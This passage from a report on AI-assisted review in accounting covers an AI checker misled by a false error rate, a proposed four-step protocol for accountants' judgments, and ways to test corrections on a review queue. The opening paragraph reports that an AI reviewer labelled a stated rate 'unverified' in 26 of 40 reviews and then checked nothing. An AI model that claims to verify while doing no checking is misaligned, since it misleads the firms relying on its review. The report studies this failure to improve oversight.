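An AI checker also needs accurate information about the first system. Lijo's AI reviewer left wrong figures in 22.5% of briefs when given the false 3% error rate, and in none when given the true rate. Instructing it to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. A firm should therefore give the checker a measured error rate or none.

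### An untested protocol for accounting judgments

Huang, Xiao and Wang's November 2026 preprint combines several of these corrections in one procedure designed for accountants:

1. The accountant records a conclusion, the evidence for it and a confidence level before seeing the AI's output.
2. The AI presents its conclusion with a source for each claim and a list of missing information. It doesn't show a percentage unless somebody has tested its calibration.
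3. The accountant answers written questions about whether they agree, what evidence either side left out, and where their reasoning differs.
4. The accountant signs a final conclusion, and the system keeps the whole record.

The protocol is a proposal, and Huang and colleagues say they haven't shown that it improves judgment. They warn that the written questions could become a formality, and that recording an early opinion could make accountants stick to a mistake. Their tests covered the coding of tasks and the integrity of records, not accountants' decisions. Their planned experiment would compare unaided judgment, AI advice, and AI advice with the written questions, but every participant would record an opinion first, so it couldn't show whether recording an opinion first helps.

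The protocol is designed for major judgments, such as whether a company can stay in business or how much a bank will lose on its loans. It might suit a $600,000 software purchase, but it would be far too slow for petrol receipts.

### Choosing a correction and testing it

The two direct tests and the system log can indicate which correction to try first.

| Finding | Correction to try first | Closest evidence |
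|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss errors in invoices they didn't open | Show the invoice and allow time to read it | Experiments on the effort of checking, none on ledger accounts |
| Reviewers open the invoice and still approve the error | Hide the proposal until they choose a category | Mixed results in other kinds of decision |
| Reviewers often change correct proposals | Require a new fact or a written rule for each override | Lending records, where overrides based on new facts did better |
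| Most errors skipped the queue | Change the routing, perhaps with a second AI | A simulation and tests on research papers |

Because the evidence is indirect, a firm should test the correction on its own queue before adopting it permanently. It can randomly assign half the items to the new screen and half to the old one, with planted errors in both. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% with reasonable reliability takes about 150 planted errors in each half, or five months at a total of 60 a month. The firm should also re-check the overrides in both halves, because a screen that makes reviewers more suspicious may raise both the detection rate and the wrongful change rate.
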